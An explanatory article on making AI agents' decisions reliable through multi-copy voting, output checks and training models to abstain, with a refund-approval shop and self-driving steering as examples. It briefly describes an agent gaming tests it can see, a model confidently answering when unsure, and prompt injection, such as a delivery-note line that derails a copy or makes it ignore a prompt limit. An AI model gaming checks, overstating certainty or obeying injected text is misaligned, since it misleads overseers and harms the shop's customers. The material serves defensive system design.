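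Some of the other figures do appear to be measurements, and they count against the calculation. About 11% of actions had contested votes, but if each answer were independently wrong 5% of the time, two or more of five would be wrong only 2.3% of the time. The team also puts the correlation between errors at about 0.08 for models from different companies. For a correlation of ρ, it proves that the error rate is at most

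(1 − ρ) × (rate with independent errors) + ρp.

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, this limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The paper nevertheless states that the system could meet the standard even with a correlation of 0.99. Solving the inequality correctly for 13 answers gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

The contested votes may be more useful than the calculated rate. In one case, the models disagreed about whether a security problem was critical, which prompted a person to review it. A system that withheld its answer whenever 13 votes left no clear winner would turn some of its most doubtful decisions into omissions.

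### Checking the output

A program that checks each reply can withhold a wrong answer even if every copy of the agent gives it, but each kind of check detects only certain errors.

| Check | What it withholds | Wrong outputs that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format validator | Replies with missing fields or values outside the permitted set | A well-formed approval of the return on day 45 |
| Tests | Programs that fail on a tested input | Programs that fail only on other inputs |
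| Proof checker | Proofs with a step that doesn't follow | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Hard limit on actions | Actions beyond a fixed amount or permission | Any wrong action within the limit |

A format validator adds almost no overhead and needs no information about the right answer. It can also check that a reply belongs to the right case. He and Yu's protocol counts votes together only if their identifiers for the request, the situation and the evidence match, so a copy that worked from yesterday's order record would not contribute to today's decision. But if all the copies read the same false record, their votes match and the check passes.

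Tests cover only the inputs the developer chose. If a coding agent writes the shop's 30-day return rule so that it wrongly refuses returns on day 30, tests for days 10, 29 and 45 would all pass. An agent that can see the tests might also write a program that handles only those three days.

A proof checker is a small program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so it can establish that a program obeys a rule on all inputs. However, someone has to write the rule in formal language and may get it wrong. If the formal version counts 30 days from purchase when the return policy counts from delivery, the checker will accept a program that applies the wrong rule. The checker also can't verify that the warehouse entered the correct return date.

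A hard limit applies whether or not an action is right. If the payment service rejects any refund above 100 euros, a mistaken refund of 80 euros still goes through, but no single mistake can cost more than 100. The shop also needs a daily cap on total refunds, since an agent could send many small ones. The payment service has to enforce both limits itself, because an agent that follows an injected instruction may ignore a limit in its prompt.

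An action can pass a perfect check of the written rule and still be unsafe. He and Yu distinguish between whether a decision is valid and whether it is safe to carry out, and a valid decision is guaranteed to be safe only if the rule includes everything that matters. For example, a refund can meet the 30-day rule and still be wrong because the shop has already paid it.

Checks can withhold right answers too. Suppose a program catches 80% of one copy's wrong decisions but also rejects 2% of its right ones. If the copy has a 10% error rate, this setup would give a right answer 88.2% of the time, no answer 9.8% of the time and a wrong answer 2% of the time. Compared with the independent pair, it would give no answer about half as often and use one model call instead of two, but it would give more than three times as many wrong answers. The shop could use both the check and the pair, because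 a check written from the policy is unlikely to miss exactly the errors that two models share.

### Training a model to abstain

A model that recognised its own doubtful answers could withhold them without needing a second copy or a checking program. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models teaches them to guess instead.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever c is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. Developers who train and select models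 for high scores on such tests will favour models that guess.

They propose telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only if c is greater than t. For example, a refund copy that is 80% sure should answer if the target is 50%, where a mistake costs one point and the expected score is 0.6. It should abstain if the target is 90%, where a mistake costs nine points and the expected score is −1.

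The paper explains an incentive but doesn't test whether new scoring rules would reduce errors in practice. The method also requires the model's confidence to be accurate. A copy that misreads a clause and is 95% sure of its reading will answer at either target. Instructions alone may not be enough. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Comparing those answers would have resulted in no answer. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, so two copies would often have agreed on a wrong number.

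2026 models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The shares of wrong and withheld answers below are calculated from the published figures. Partial answers are counted as withheld, and the last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
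|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier, different set of questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't give the right answer it usually gives a wrong one, whereas Carbon usually abstains. Under ordinary scoring, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. If each wrong answer loses a point, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. Carbon is better whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 times the benefit of a right one. A shop that pays out money based on the answers would probably prefer Carbon.

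How often a model abstains can change a great deal between versions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, while Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4% in October 2026. The questions changed in between, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, however, reports that Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, which raised its rate by 14 points to 50%. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

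The hallucination rate is a poor target by itself, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In an earlier 2026 edition of the Artificial Analysis test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score. These tests measure what models remember, whereas the shop's copies can read the policy and the order, so the shop would have to measure abstention again on refund requests.

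If a model doesn't abstain outright, the voter could discard replies that sound unsure, but *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that this would help little. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Discarding every hedged answer would therefore remove only a quarter of the errors, and the share of wrong answers among the rest would fall from about 44% to 40%. When a question omitted something needed to answer it and the model answered anyway, it stated an assumption or noted the gap in only 5.7% of cases.

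### What silence costs

Giving no answer works for payment approvals because the shop can hold the money until a person decides. With 1,000 requests a day, the independent pair would send 184 to a person. If that person always decided correctly, this would prevent 94 of the 100 wrong decisions a single copy would make. Ignoring the cost of running the second copy, the pair is worth using if a wrong decision costs more than about two reviews.

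In a larger group, abstentions on valid requests can cancel the benefit of fewer wrong approvals. In the earlier example, the shop needed eight copies because one might be malicious, four honest ones might approve the same invalid request, and one might fail to support a valid one. If training halves the wrong approvals to two but two more copies may abstain on a valid request, the shop still needs eight. If the copies learn to abstain only on invalid requests, just one valid vote is lost and six copies are enough. Training to abstain helps most when it teaches the model to tell valid requests from invalid ones.

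An attacker can also cause silence. Misleading one copy in a comparison pair is enough to block a payment, while getting a wrong payment requires making both copies give the same wrong answer. For example, a line in a delivery note that makes copy B reply in the wrong format would stop the refund. With a majority vote of three copies, the refund would still go through if only B read the note, but if all three read it, none might give a usable answer. A difficult request can have the same effect without any attacker.

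Whether an attacker can profit from the copies' silence depends on what the shop does next. If the shop automatically approves requests that have waited 14 days, a fraudster has a reason to confuse the copies and wait. An attacker could also flood the shop with difficult requests until overwhelmed reviewers approve cases without reading them. The shop should keep the money on hold until someone decides, and limit how many unresolved requests one customer can create.

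A moving car can't wait for a person in this way. At 100 kilometres an hour, it travels 28 metres every second. If two steering modules compare their outputs ten times a second and disagree once in 1,000 comparisons, they will give no command once every 100 seconds on average. The car can repeat its last command for a fraction of a second, but fog or an unfamiliar object may make the modules disagree for much longer.

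The designer therefore has to provide a backup that acts when the modules don't. A third module could let the car follow the two that agree, or a simpler controller could slow the car and bring it to the roadside. Stopping is not always safe either, such as in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, and an attacker who can make the modules disagree could choose such a place. The backup also needs its own sensors and software, or the fault that stopped the main modules may disable it too.
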